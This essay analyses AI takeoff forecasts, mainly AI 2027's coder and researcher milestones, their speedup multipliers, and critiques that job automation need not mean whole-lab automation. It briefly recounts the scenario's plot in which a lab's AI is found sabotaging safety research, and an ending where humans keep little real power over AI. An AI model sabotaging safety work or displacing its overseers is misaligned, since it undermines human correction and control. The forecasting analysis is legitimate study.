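# Individual-role milestones and whole-lab automation in AI takeoff scenarios

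## The role milestones and the objection to them

A role milestone is the point at which forecasters say AI can do a particular human job at least as well as the people who hold it. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Scenarios of fast takeoff rely mainly on milestones for two jobs, coder and researcher at frontier AI labs, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Forecasters who expect takeoff to last months or a few years reason that AI able to do AI research would help to build its successor, which would be even better at research.

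Critics doubt that automating one job after another would ever amount to whole-lab automation, in which a lab keeps producing better models with no human work in any function.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives practical reasons why AI research is automated early in these scenarios. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, a lab that automates it gains an advantage over its rivals, and AI companies have better data on their own workflows than anyone else.

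### What a frontier lab does

A better model starts with an idea for a change, such as a different network design, a cheaper way to train, or a new kind of practice problem. Someone writes the code and tries it in a run just large enough to expose the bugs, then in a somewhat larger one. Researchers seldom test an idea at full size. They extrapolate from small runs, and only the ideas that pass several rounds of tests go into the next big training run, which takes months.

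Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, describe a typical month of this. Most of the lab's compute (its specialised chips and the hours available on them) goes to the big run already under way. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with even smaller warm-up runs in between. While one team writes code or analyses its results, the chips run another team's experiment. Somebody therefore has to decide how much compute each team gets, and each allocation affects what the other teams can do that week.

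Preparing training data is a separate line of work. Labs gather, filter and increasingly generate data for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. They also build practice tasks for the later phase, post-training, and supply the reward signal that marks an attempt as good or bad. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), public evidence suggests that the leading companies are close to handing AI all the execution of this work, along with the writing of most research code.

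Evaluation, safety review and release come next. Evaluators measure what the finished model can do. Safety staff look for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and whoever has the authority decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what restrictions. Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to keep their most capable models for internal use. Labs can still use an unreleased model to work on its successor, so someone also has to set the terms of internal use.

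Coding is one part of all this, and so is research in the sense in which a lab would advertise for a researcher.

### The ladder of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, as its AI progresses from helping with code to surpassing people at every kind of thinking. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the scenario's authors, wrote *Takeoff Forecast* to explain how fast the final part of that progression might go. The forecast sets out four milestones and uses two quantities to estimate their dates.

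The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Software here means the algorithms and data that convert computing power into ability. The multiplier excludes growth in chip supply. At a multiplier of 5, a lab makes as much software progress in one week as the same people would make in five weeks without AI.

Human-only time is how long a lab would need to reach the next milestone with the same staff and chips but no help from the AI system it has just built. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already qualifies, which makes the wait zero. Otherwise, their median is four years. At five times the speed, four years of work would take about ten months. The speed multiplier also rises along the way, towards its value at the next milestone, and their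 simulation gives a median wait of 0.3 years, or roughly four months.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next rung (median) | Median forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder but faster and more cheaply | 5 | 4 years (or zero, with 15% probability) | March 2027 (assumed) |
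| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | n/a | April 2028 |

The three human-only times add up to about 118 years, while the median forecast for the whole progression is about one year. Nearly all of the speed in the forecast therefore comes from the multipliers, so an error in them could change it greatly. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they are very uncertain. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

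The same month, the AI Futures Project published a new model. Its first milestone is the automated coder (AC), which must be able to replace a lab's human coders but need not match a workforce thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland says the original timelines model overstated how much AI help would speed up progress toward the first milestone. His group now considers full coding automation by 2027 less likely.

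In Kokotajlo and Lifland's main case, leading human scientists still choose the experiments and direct large teams of AI agents, so it would be unfair to read the lowest milestone as a claim about the whole lab. They suppose that coding becomes about a hundred times faster but estimate only a fivefold gain in the lab's progress, because people must still wait for runs to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

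Their bolder claim is about the superhuman researcher, the stage at which they write, "Now all the labor is automated." They divide AI software research into selecting experiments and implementing them, so an AI system that does both leaves no labour over. Some people in the field see an even smaller gap between the coding and research milestones. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought that a model really good at coding was almost there as an AI researcher and might need only a little more work. But the two-part division omits safety review, release and running the organisation. Anyone who thinks these count towards a lab's progress will reject the claim that all the labour is automated.

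### The drop-in remote worker

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner offered another picture of AI in a job, the drop-in remote worker. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer was plausible by 2027. He compared the chatbots of the day to a smart new hire five minutes after arrival, with no knowledge of the company's documents, code or people. They also could not work on a problem for days or use a computer as an employee does. He expected labs to remove all of these limitations within a few years. The result would be an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a human hire, messages colleagues on Slack, submits changes to the shared code and works alone for weeks to finish a large project.

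The idea of a drop-in worker matters here because a company would have to change little to use one. Aschenbrenner granted that weaker models need a great deal of "schlep", meaning that a company has to change its workflows and build infrastructure before it gets much value from them. A drop-in worker would avoid most of that work because it could use the accounts, message channels, manuals and managers that already exist for people. He even thought that integrating weaker models might take longer than developing drop-in workers, so that the economic value of AI would jump when drop-in workers arrived.

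Aschenbrenner took much the same view of research. He described an AI researcher's job as reading the literature, coming up with questions, implementing experiments to answer them, interpreting the results and repeating, all of which can be done at a computer. He extrapolated from that job description to hundreds of millions of automated researchers, who could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

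The drop-in worker and the AI 2027 ladder are both based on the assumptions that the job is the natural unit of AI progress and that the lab will keep operating around whoever or whatever holds each job.

### The objection

Suppose one team at a lab discovers that a batch of training data damages a model's arithmetic. The discovery helps only if it reaches the people who choose the data for the big run and they have reason to trust it. Someone must also have recorded which earlier runs used the same batch, and someone must have the authority and the willingness to interrupt an expensive run because of the finding. Even if everyone involved is excellent at their job, the lab can still train on the bad data for another month.

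Critics of the role milestones say that much of a lab's ability lies in hand-offs between roles, shared records, review and the authority to decide. None of these belongs to a single role, so a test of how well AI does the coder's or researcher's job will not measure them. Researchers who study teamwork use the term "distributed cognition" for thinking that people and their tools do together. Companies also design roles for people to fill, so a list of roles may not accurately describe the work a company needs done.

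This objection is compatible with capable AI. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs and that self-improvement is real, but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. A critic can even grant that a superhuman coder exists. If it produces ten times as much code but the lab's reviewers can read only twice as much as before, most of the extra code waits in a queue or is merged unread.

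How serious this is in practice remains unclear. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and largely miss the rest of the research process, such as generating and prioritising ideas. It also notes that nobody outside the labs can readily tell how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* draws a series of stages from its interviews, in which AI first speeds up everyone's research while human oversight remains the bottleneck, and only later carries out complete research cycles independently.

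A related complaint is that some work doesn't fit on any list of tasks. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a forum essay, argues that breaking a big AI research project into tasks leaves a good deal of "dark matter" that fits no category. Its main example, however, is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results. Individual researchers have this skill to varying degrees, and the definition of the superhuman researcher already includes it. The difficulty of training taste into AI may delay that milestone, but it does not support the objection, which requires that a lab would still lack something once AI had reached it.

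Authority is the better example, and AI 2027 includes a case of it. In Lifland's account of the plot on AXRP, OpenBrain's staff find signs that its AI is sabotaging AI safety research, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to keep racing or slow down. The scenario's two endings follow from that vote. Gains in coding or research ability would not have determined who sits on the committee or whether the lab obeys it.

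### The reply

Defenders of the milestones reply that everything an organisation contributes comes from what the people in it do. Hand-offs, records and reviews, for example, depend on employees writing handover notes, keeping logs, reading code and calling meetings. An AI system that outperforms every employee at everything, they argue, would do those things too.

AI might also need less organisation. Human labs pass work between people partly because nobody can keep the whole project in mind. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to keep an entire codebase in mind and to share context with one another far more fully than human colleagues can. He expects the lab to train one of them in its ways of working and then copy it, with no office politics among the copies. If he is right, some of what the critics value in a lab compensates for human limits that AI does not share.

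Aschenbrenner does allow for some friction. In the timetable he considers realistic, early automated engineers speed up the work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027. Automated researchers then take over more than 90% of the work and raise the pace to three times or more, with some human bottlenecks left and "hiccups in coordinating a giant organization of automated researchers" still to work out. The pace reaches ten times in 2028 or 2029. Aschenbrenner thus expects the coordination problems to take about a year to resolve, while for the critics coordination may be most of what is left to automate.

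The reply is true almost by definition for the final milestone, since AI that surpasses the best human at every cognitive task also surpasses the best manager and the best reviewer. It is weaker for the earlier milestones. A superhuman coder by definition leaves the choice of experiments to someone else, and an AI that can do the best researcher's job cannot necessarily do every other job. Yet the forecast already assumes a multiplier of 5 for the coder and 25 for the researcher, and without them it would not reach the final milestone so soon.

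A lab may also not permit an AI to do a job it is able to do. For example, it could reserve the approval of releases for people even if its AI were fully able to approve them. Defenders can answer that this would be a choice, and that competition would erode it. Lifland told AXRP that in the racing ending of AI 2027, some humans may still be formally supposed to approve things but have little real power, because a country that didn't put its AI in charge would lose to one that did. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how companies and governments behave under pressure, and measuring an AI system's skill at a job cannot confirm it.

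The dispute raises two empirical questions. The first is whether gains in single roles add up to gains for the whole lab. The second is, if they do so only in part, how much smaller the speedups would be than forecast and whether takeoff could still last only about a year.

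## What the milestone definitions cover

Whether gains in single roles add up to gains for a whole lab depends partly on what forecasters count as the role. "The job of the best human AI researcher" could mean the work in that person's job description, or everything somebody has to do before a better model exists. AI 2027 includes long definitions for its one-line milestones. These were defended in public within weeks of publication, and the wording has since been changed.

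### The wording

Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of the superhuman coder, a company could use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent would finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's top coder needs. The agents must also be able to match this speedup over top coders with other specialities. Coding tasks include implementing experiments, but not coming up with them or prioritizing them.

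The definition of the superhuman AI researcher uses the same numbers, with the best researcher as the standard and no stated exclusions. Kokotajlo and Lifland project that OpenBrain could run about 200,000 copies in 2027 on that 5% of its compute. They treat these copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents, each working thirty times as fast as the best human.

According to one footnote, the number of agents is measured relative to the research staff the company would have had without automation, so a company can't get closer to the milestone by dismissing researchers. According to another, an agent's speed excludes time spent waiting for experiments and any other delay that isn't thinking time. If an agent writes an experiment in ten minutes and then waits three days for permission to run it, its speed is based only on the ten minutes.

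The automated coder milestone in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model drops the thirtyfold requirements. An AI meets it if a lab could remove all its human coders, run the AI on 5% of its compute, and make progress as fast as a lab with human coders and no AI. In the summary, the new version of the superhuman AI researcher makes all human researchers obsolete, but the forecasting model tests only for research taste. An AI qualifies once it gives a lab as much taste as a staff of human researchers who are all as skilled as the best one.

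The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the wording again. It defines the automated coder's arrival as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), kept this test. In that post, Lifland describes the superhuman coder as similar to the automated coder but somewhat stronger.

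| Milestone | Date of wording | What the AI must do | What the wording leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | April 2025 | Coding tasks 30 times as fast as the top coder, with 30 agents per researcher, on 5% of compute | Thinking of experiments and ranking them |
| SAR | April 2025 | The best researcher's job, with the same speed and numbers | Not stated |
| AC | December 2025 | As much coding alone as the lab's human coders would do without AI | Research direction |
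| SAR | December 2025 | Research taste equal to that of a staff made up of the best researchers | Nothing in research; other functions not stated |
| AC | 2026 | Coding worth more to the company than that of all its software engineers | Everything except coding |

### The exchange of April 2025

Steve Newman, who expected AI to progress much more slowly than it does in the scenario, raised the question of scope in his essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, says that speeding up part of a process helps less and less as the remaining part comes to take up most of the time. Newman argued that experiments are only part of building a model, alongside data work, evaluations and safety checks. He expected this list to grow, since law, business planning and other fields might each need their own way of generating training data and judging the results,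 probably with help from experts in that field.

Some of these activities would be harder to automate than others, and Newman thought a lab would struggle to work around the harder ones. For example, if nobody can reliably judge a model's answers to subjective questions, faster progress elsewhere won't improve those answers. Speeding up the work by a factor of hundreds or thousands would require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of it.

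Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler form of this objection. They imagined an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but does nothing to speed up implementing them, which takes half of the researchers' time. Progress could still more than double, because the lab would learn more from each experiment. Newman replied that this argument works when progress is the product of two factors, but that a lab has many more.

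Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who didn't co-write the scenario, then disputed Newman's reading of the milestones by comparing AI research to pure mathematics. He expected that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, running a thousand times faster, would advance mathematics more than a thousand times faster. Mathematics involves many different activities too, but the mathematicians can already do them or learn to. The same holds for AI research once a superhuman AI researcher exists, because by definition it does everything the human researchers would have done, and does it better. In Greenblatt's view, a serious argument against large speedups had to be about scarce compute.

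He added that each milestone refers to the AI's "weakest bottlenecking capability". A superhuman coder has to outdo every research engineer at all pure engineering tasks, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest. A superhuman AI researcher has to outdo all human researchers in the same way. He first said that such a system must be better than people at basically everything except vision, but later said only that it would probably need to be competitive with the best human experts at basically everything else.

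Newman asked whether an AI researcher would have to be a superb creative writer to improve a model's creative writing. Greenblatt thought not, since human researchers improve models at things they are mediocre at. He said the AI needs the underlying ability to reason and to learn from few examples, as people do, and could then pick up most other things on the job. He thought expertise from outside machine learning and software was almost never important, with the possible exception of expertise in acquiring data from people, which he thought labs would eventually not need.

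Lifland's answer was more limited. He said the milestones should cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research. He was mostly inclined to leave out work that neither group does. The main example he could think of was data collection, which he wanted to treat separately. He also said he hadn't put much effort into defining the exact range of activities. The published wording reflects this, since the version of the coder definition that Newman quotes compares the number of agents with the company's research engineers, while the takeoff forecast compares it with all human researchers.

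Newman conceded that his bottleneck objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. An AI that outperforms people at every activity involved in building a better model cannot be held back by a lack of skill at any of them. But he called "superhuman AI researcher" a very bad term for such an AI because it strongly suggests a narrower system. Newman, who had written a long critique of the forecast, said he would never have guessed the intended meaning.

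### What each reading costs the forecast

In the same exchange, Newman said that a milestone covering only what a researcher does could arrive fairly early, but much of the lab's work would remain unautomated, so he would expect a smaller multiplier. The large multiplier becomes easier to believe if the milestone covers the full range of work, but then the forecast's range of 1.5 to 10 years of unaided human work between coder and researcher looked unreasonably short to him.

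On the broad reading, the superhuman researcher is also close to whole-lab automation, and a lab would have only weaker systems to speed up the work of building it. The same applies to the milestone before it, the superhuman coder. If the coder has to plan a months-long project, keep it on course, notice its own mistakes and understand what the scientists want, it is already a very general system, and people must develop it with only earlier AI to help.

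Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasoning suggests that they used a different reading for each half of the calculation. When they estimate the human-only time, they imagine training an AI to manage a team of superhuman coders, with assignments such as replicating a paper, improving on a published result or predicting an experiment's outcome. These are all research in the narrow sense. But when they describe what the finished system does for the lab, they assume all the labour is automated. The forecast therefore needs an argument that training an AI in research also makes it able to do the rest of the lab's work.

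Lifland expects skills to arrive more evenly than Newman does. Coding looks easy to automate because a program either passes its tests or fails, which gives a clear training signal. But a coding project that takes a person months has few checkable results along the way, and its goals are often vague. He concluded that an AI able to do months of coding would have overcome much of what makes other long tasks hard, so the fuzzier skills should follow not much later. He also considers research taste the key skill and expects it to transfer well between domains.

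If Lifland is right, reaching the broad milestone takes little extra time, and Newman's choice matters much less. If abilities stay uneven, a lab could have an outstanding automated researcher for years while people still do the work around it. The definitions don't show which of these will happen. Greenblatt defended the broad reading but thought the progress multipliers that went with it were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

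The broad reading also leaves less room for weaknesses in the AI than it first appears to. One of the forecast's authors told Greenblatt that the AI could be worse than people at a few activities, provided it still did the whole job thirty times as fast. Greenblatt accepted this as long as those activities were not bottlenecks and adding human researchers would contribute almost nothing. The definition therefore requires that no bottleneck remain, and anyone who says that a particular system has reached the milestone still has to show that this is true.

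### What is left when every skill is covered

Another commenter under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* sorted a lab's work into six groups: algorithmic research, training-system engineering, data, safety research and evaluation, turning models into products, and physical computing infrastructure. Following Lifland, the commenter set data aside, and argued that safety and products could also be excluded because a lab could improve its models internally without them. In the commenter's view, even a fairly narrow superhuman researcher and coder would cover research and engineering, leaving only the physical infrastructure in doubt.

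This removes half of the list without any AI learning to do the work. A lab could train a successor without a safety evaluation, but someone with the authority to skip it would have to decide to do so. Greenblatt's broad reading includes the skill of evaluating a model, but not the authority to waive the evaluation or to stop a training run when the results are bad.

Access is a similar case. The definitions allot the AI 5% of the compute to think with, but most of the experiments run on the rest. A human researcher at a lab has an account, a share of the chips, and perhaps access to the unreleased model. A lab could give an AI all of these in an afternoon, so lack of access is a weaker objection than lack of skill, but the lab might not want to. Brendan, a co-author of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will be the bottleneck for the automated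 coder. Roughly, this means the AI might have the technical skill but be less useful because of its judgement or intentions.

Since August 2026, the forecasters have made their dates conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. They acknowledge that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had assumed it while their published notes implied the opposite. The condition is reasonable for a forecast of capability, but it means that the date for the superhuman researcher is not a forecast of when a lab would let such a system run its research.

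Accountability is harder to transfer to an AI than access is. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, draws on engineers' own accounts of their work to identify three bottlenecks to automation: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the result and being accountable for it, and the deep understanding of the code, the business and its environment that both of these require. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes the passage and adds that AI also helps him with the deciding. An AI could also acquire the skills of verification and understanding. But accountability requires someone whom a customer, a board or a court can hold responsible if the product fails, and better code does not provide that person even if it reduces the number of failures.

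Some of the other parties are outside the lab. One commenter under Newman's essay, who seemed familiar with data centres, noted that AI labs tend to rent their computing from cloud companies. Somebody has to reserve time on thousands of chips and secure the budget. Technicians then lay cables, replace failed parts and test the machines under load. An AI could draft the contract and diagnose many of the faults, but the cloud company would still decide whether to sign, and the technicians would still work at human speed.

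This matters less for Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast than the commenter supposed, because they assume no growth in training compute. A lab that improves its software on the machines it already has doesn't need a new power line. It still needs the machines repaired and the rental agreement renewed. It may also need new data from people, which Lifland treats separately and Greenblatt names as his possible exception. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data (training material generated by AI) to reduce that need. Their progress multiplier doesn't measure this benefit, because the lab they compare against, which otherwise has no AI help, can also use AI to generate synthetic data.

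### The layoff test

The 2026 definition of the automated coder avoids many of these problems because it requires much less. It covers only software engineers, so the company can still rely on human researchers to choose experiments, human managers, and people in every other role. It also replaces a long list of coding skills with one judgement that a company could in principle make, which is whether it would rather lose its engineers or its AI.

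The test compares the output a company would lose without the AI with the output it would lose without its engineers. Passing doesn't show that the company could do without engineers and lose little output. Suppose a lab produces 100 units of software with both, 30 with engineers alone and 35 with AI alone. The AI would pass because the lab would choose to keep it over the engineers, but losing the engineers would still reduce output by 65 units.

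The gap is much wider using the forecasters' own numbers. In the August update, Kokotajlo's median for coding uplift at this milestone is 20, and the group's full model gives 32. An uplift of 20 means that engineers with AI produce twenty times as much as engineers without it. Under the December definition, an AI that only just qualifies produces as much alone as the engineers do alone. Together they would therefore produce about twenty times as much as the AI alone, and the lab would lose about 95% of its coding output if it dismissed the engineers. No lab in that position would lay them all off unless it were forced to choose between them and the AI. The loss would be this large probably because the engineers would by then spend their time on the few tasks the AI does badly, and without them those tasks would hold up everything else. The loss would shrink, perhaps quickly, as the AI improved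 beyond the threshold.

A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know the milestone had been reached, since no company is likely to face the choice. The reader also asked whether AI might make development ten or a hundred times faster before the engineers could be let go. According to the August figures, a tenfold gain would come first.

Another reader, commenting on the August update on the AI Futures Project's site, doubted that uplift could show how close AI is to working alone, because multiplying a programmer's output by any number gives zero when there is no programmer. Someone replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding and will eventually do all of it, so growing uplift is a valid proxy for how far AI is from working alone. This is reasonable if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones, but uplift is a poor guide if the last tasks are the ones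 that let a person direct the AI.

The reader illustrated this with two ways of working. In one, a programmer plans a component, prepares the code repository and gives the AI a defined task. In the other, a manager asks for the system to do something new, and the AI plans the component, sets up the repository and builds it. The reader granted that a manager who understands code might soon work the second way, but asked, "how do you get code-savvy managers in a company without coders?"

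Managers who once wrote code will still remember how after a takeoff of a year or so, so losing general knowledge of programming isn't a great problem over that period. Knowledge of the lab's own code would go out of date much sooner, because the AI would be rewriting it every day and nobody would have to read it. If many years passed between the automated coder and the superhuman researcher, the lab would also run short of people who had ever learned to program. An AI that checked and explained its own work well enough could make up for both losses, but the layoff test doesn't require that.

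The same reader suggested instead measuring how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully ship software, or whether adding employees who can't code has begun to increase a company's output of code. The reader later added that AI's help for trained programmers might stall while managers learned to ask the AI directly, or that the best programmers might far exceed a 32-fold uplift before any manager was ready to do without them.

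### The drop-in remote worker on both readings

Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" milestone has the same ambiguity. On the narrow reading, an agent qualifies if it can do what a remote employee does at a keyboard. A lab could use thousands of these agents and still not run itself, if it relied on people to assign the projects, settle conflicts between them and approve the results.

On the broad reading, the agent can hold any remote job, including those of the manager who assigns projects and the head of safety review. Defined this broadly, the milestone would justify much larger claims about speed, but it would no longer be an early step toward full automation. Greenblatt expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive at basically the same time as a "superhuman blind remote worker", apart from niche expertise that requires a lot of contact with people or the physical world.

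A later AI Futures Project milestone resembles the broad version. It is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the December 2025 model, such an AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, not necessarily all at once, but it would have to be able to do any tenth of them at the same time. A tenth is far more jobs than a frontier lab has, so the AI could fill all or nearly all of a lab's remote jobs. The definition also assumes that the AI has the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

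The three-month allowance is sensible, but it removes part of the drop-in worker's appeal, which was that a company could use it immediately with few changes. An agent that replaces one employee can rely on the people who keep the company running, but agents that replace everyone would have to do that work themselves or build something else.

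## How scenario forecasts get from a role to a speedup

To get from jobs to dates, AI 2027 uses two speedup multipliers, 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. No lab has had either system, so Kokotajlo and Lifland based both numbers on their own estimates and a few small, informal surveys. Lifland told AXRP that the group wrote the timelines and takeoff forecasts fairly late, when changing the pace of the story would have meant a lot of rewriting. The group used the takeoff forecast to help decide how far apart to place the milestones, but otherwise both forecasts mainly explained the group's reasoning.

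### The superhuman coder

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate that coding would get about 100 times faster, given the milestone's thirtyfold speed and numbers and agents that all match the best coder rather than the average one. Coding then takes almost no time, and experiments are limited mainly by the supply of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland next list several ways a lab could use the faster coding to learn more from the same chips, and give a range for each.

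The largest gain comes from "flexible prioritisation", which means putting all of a lab's experiment compute into one project for a while and then into another. Suppose a lab gives its most valuable team a fifth of its experiment compute. Giving that team all of it would make the team only about 1.5 times as fast today, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the next experiment. A superhuman coder would have the next experiment ready almost at once, so the team could go about five times as fast.

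Teams could also redesign experiments to run at a smaller scale and test more variables at once. They could waste less compute by checking each experiment for bugs beforehand and watching it as it runs, whereas medium-sized experiments at today's labs often run overnight with nobody watching. Kokotajlo and Lifland discount these gains slightly because the agents would all be copies of one another and share the same blind spots.

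| Source of the change | Superhuman coder | What the superhuman researcher adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Less waste (for the researcher: better design, debugging and early stopping) | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Better research taste from more thinking | n/a | 2 to 8 |
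| Better research taste from better thinking | n/a | 1.5 to 5 |
| The coder's own multiplier | n/a | 5 |
| Combined | 5.8 | 417 |

Multiplying the coder's factors gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast 5, which they call "just a guess".

The middle of the range for flexible prioritisation is about 2.1. The other four factors alone would give about 2.7, so roughly half of the coder's multiplier depends on a change in how the lab allocates its chips. Fast coding makes this change worthwhile, but the lab still has to let someone take compute away from every other team for a week, and those teams have to accept it.

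### The superhuman researcher: two ways of multiplying

For the researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first tried the same kind of breakdown. They listed what an automated researcher would add to the coder, including two gains in research taste, and multiplied these together. The result was 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. This felt too high to them, so they relied on other methods.

Their doubt about 417 also applies to the 5, because both come from the same method. The factors the researcher adds to the coder's multiply to about 83, but the final forecast of 25 allows only another factor of 5. People who estimate many gains separately and multiply them often get a larger total than they would estimate directly. In interviews that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for their third estimate, the separate gains multiplied to about 14 on average, but the same people put the total at about 5. If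 the coder's breakdown is inflated by the same proportion, its 5.8 would fall to about 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the implausible 417 as a reason to lower the coder's multiplier, but they also consider that a superhuman coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build richer training tasks, which favors a higher one.

They next imagined the lab changing in steps and used survey answers to estimate the effects of some of them. In the first step, every researcher and engineer works 30 times as fast. The chips don't speed up, so researchers have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thinking, and the estimate has to account for how much that slows their progress.

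In a Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, with a median of 1.18. Only these six also estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, which is the estimate the calculation needs. Their median answer was 60% of their current speed, and answers ranged from 20% to no slowdown.

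Kokotajlo and Lifland thought frontier research depended more on compute than the work of these six did, so they lowered 60% to 40%. They then extended this from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 22%, which gives a speedup of about 7 (22% of 30). Their formula (0.4 raised to the power of log 30 divided by log 10) actually gives 26%, which would make the speedup nearly 8. The choice of 40% matters much more than this error. The unadjusted 60% would give a speedup of about 14, and the lowest of the six answers about 3.

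The remaining steps are simpler:

- Thirty times as many researchers working in parallel adds a factor of 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at this by brainstorming what the extra workers could do, such as watching experiments, thinking harder about their design, and pursuing theory that needs few chips.
- Making everyone as good as the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company matched its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25. A real company already has some outstanding people, so they counted half of this gain in multiplicative terms, which is the square root, 2.5.
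- Replacing a varied staff with copies of one system multiplies the result by somewhere between about 0.25 and 0.95. They describe this range as a wild guess, and its effect is to halve the total.

Multiplying 7, 3, 2.5 and about a half gives 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. Of the two authors, Lifland would have raised the initial 7 to about 10 because AI doesn't sleep, while Kokotajlo kept it at 7.

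### The interviews about a whole company

Their third estimate uses interviews about a hypothetical company in which AI has replaced everyone. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes the interviews, conducted in March 2024 with five current or former researchers from leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of each person at their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as that person and able to do anything the person could do with a computer and the internet. Compute would keep growing as it had in recent years, and the copies would run on additional chips. The script told interviewees that "your whole company is basically fully automated".

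The interviewees then estimated how long it would take this company to make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

| Interviewee | Ordinary progress, and time needed with automation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10, then about 3 |
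| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3, then 5 to 10 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland take the log-mean, an average that gives a doubling and a halving equal weight, and get about 5. Without the third interviewee, it would be between 3 and 4. Forethought found all five interviewees through its authors' professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

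To get from 5 to 24, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by 2 and then by about 2.5.

They double the figure because the interviewees estimated overall progress, while the progress multiplier covers only software. If growth in training compute accounts for half of current progress and doesn't speed up, the exact software speedup is twice the overall speedup, minus one. An overall speedup of 5 therefore requires a software speedup of 9, close to the 10 they use, but for the lowest answer, 1.5, the correct figure is 2 rather than 3. The assumption about compute's share matters more than this approximation. For an overall speedup of 5, the required software speedup would be 7 if software accounted for two-thirds of current progress, and 13 if it accounted for one-third.

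Some respondents may also not have answered about overall progress. The script's question was about "capabilities progress", but Forethought says its study is mainly about the effect on algorithmic progress. Anyone who answered about algorithmic progress had already given the software figure, so doubling their answer would count the same effect twice.

The factor of 2.5 accounts for talent. The interviewees imagined copies of their actual colleagues, whereas every superhuman researcher matches the best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland base the factor on the survey of eight friends described above, taking the square root of its 6.25 figure. Some of that 6.25 came from better engineering, which adds less when engineering is already abundant. The same respondents put the gain from research taste alone at 3.25, which Kokotajlo and Lifland use for the milestones beyond the superhuman researcher. Using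 its square root, 1.8, here would reduce the estimate from 24 to about 18.

A larger problem is that this method has no discount for lack of diversity. Thirty copies of each employee are as varied as the employees. When Kokotajlo and Lifland replace them with copies of a single excellent researcher, they account for the gain in talent but not the loss of variety. They halved their previous estimate because of that loss, and applying the same discount here would give about 12.

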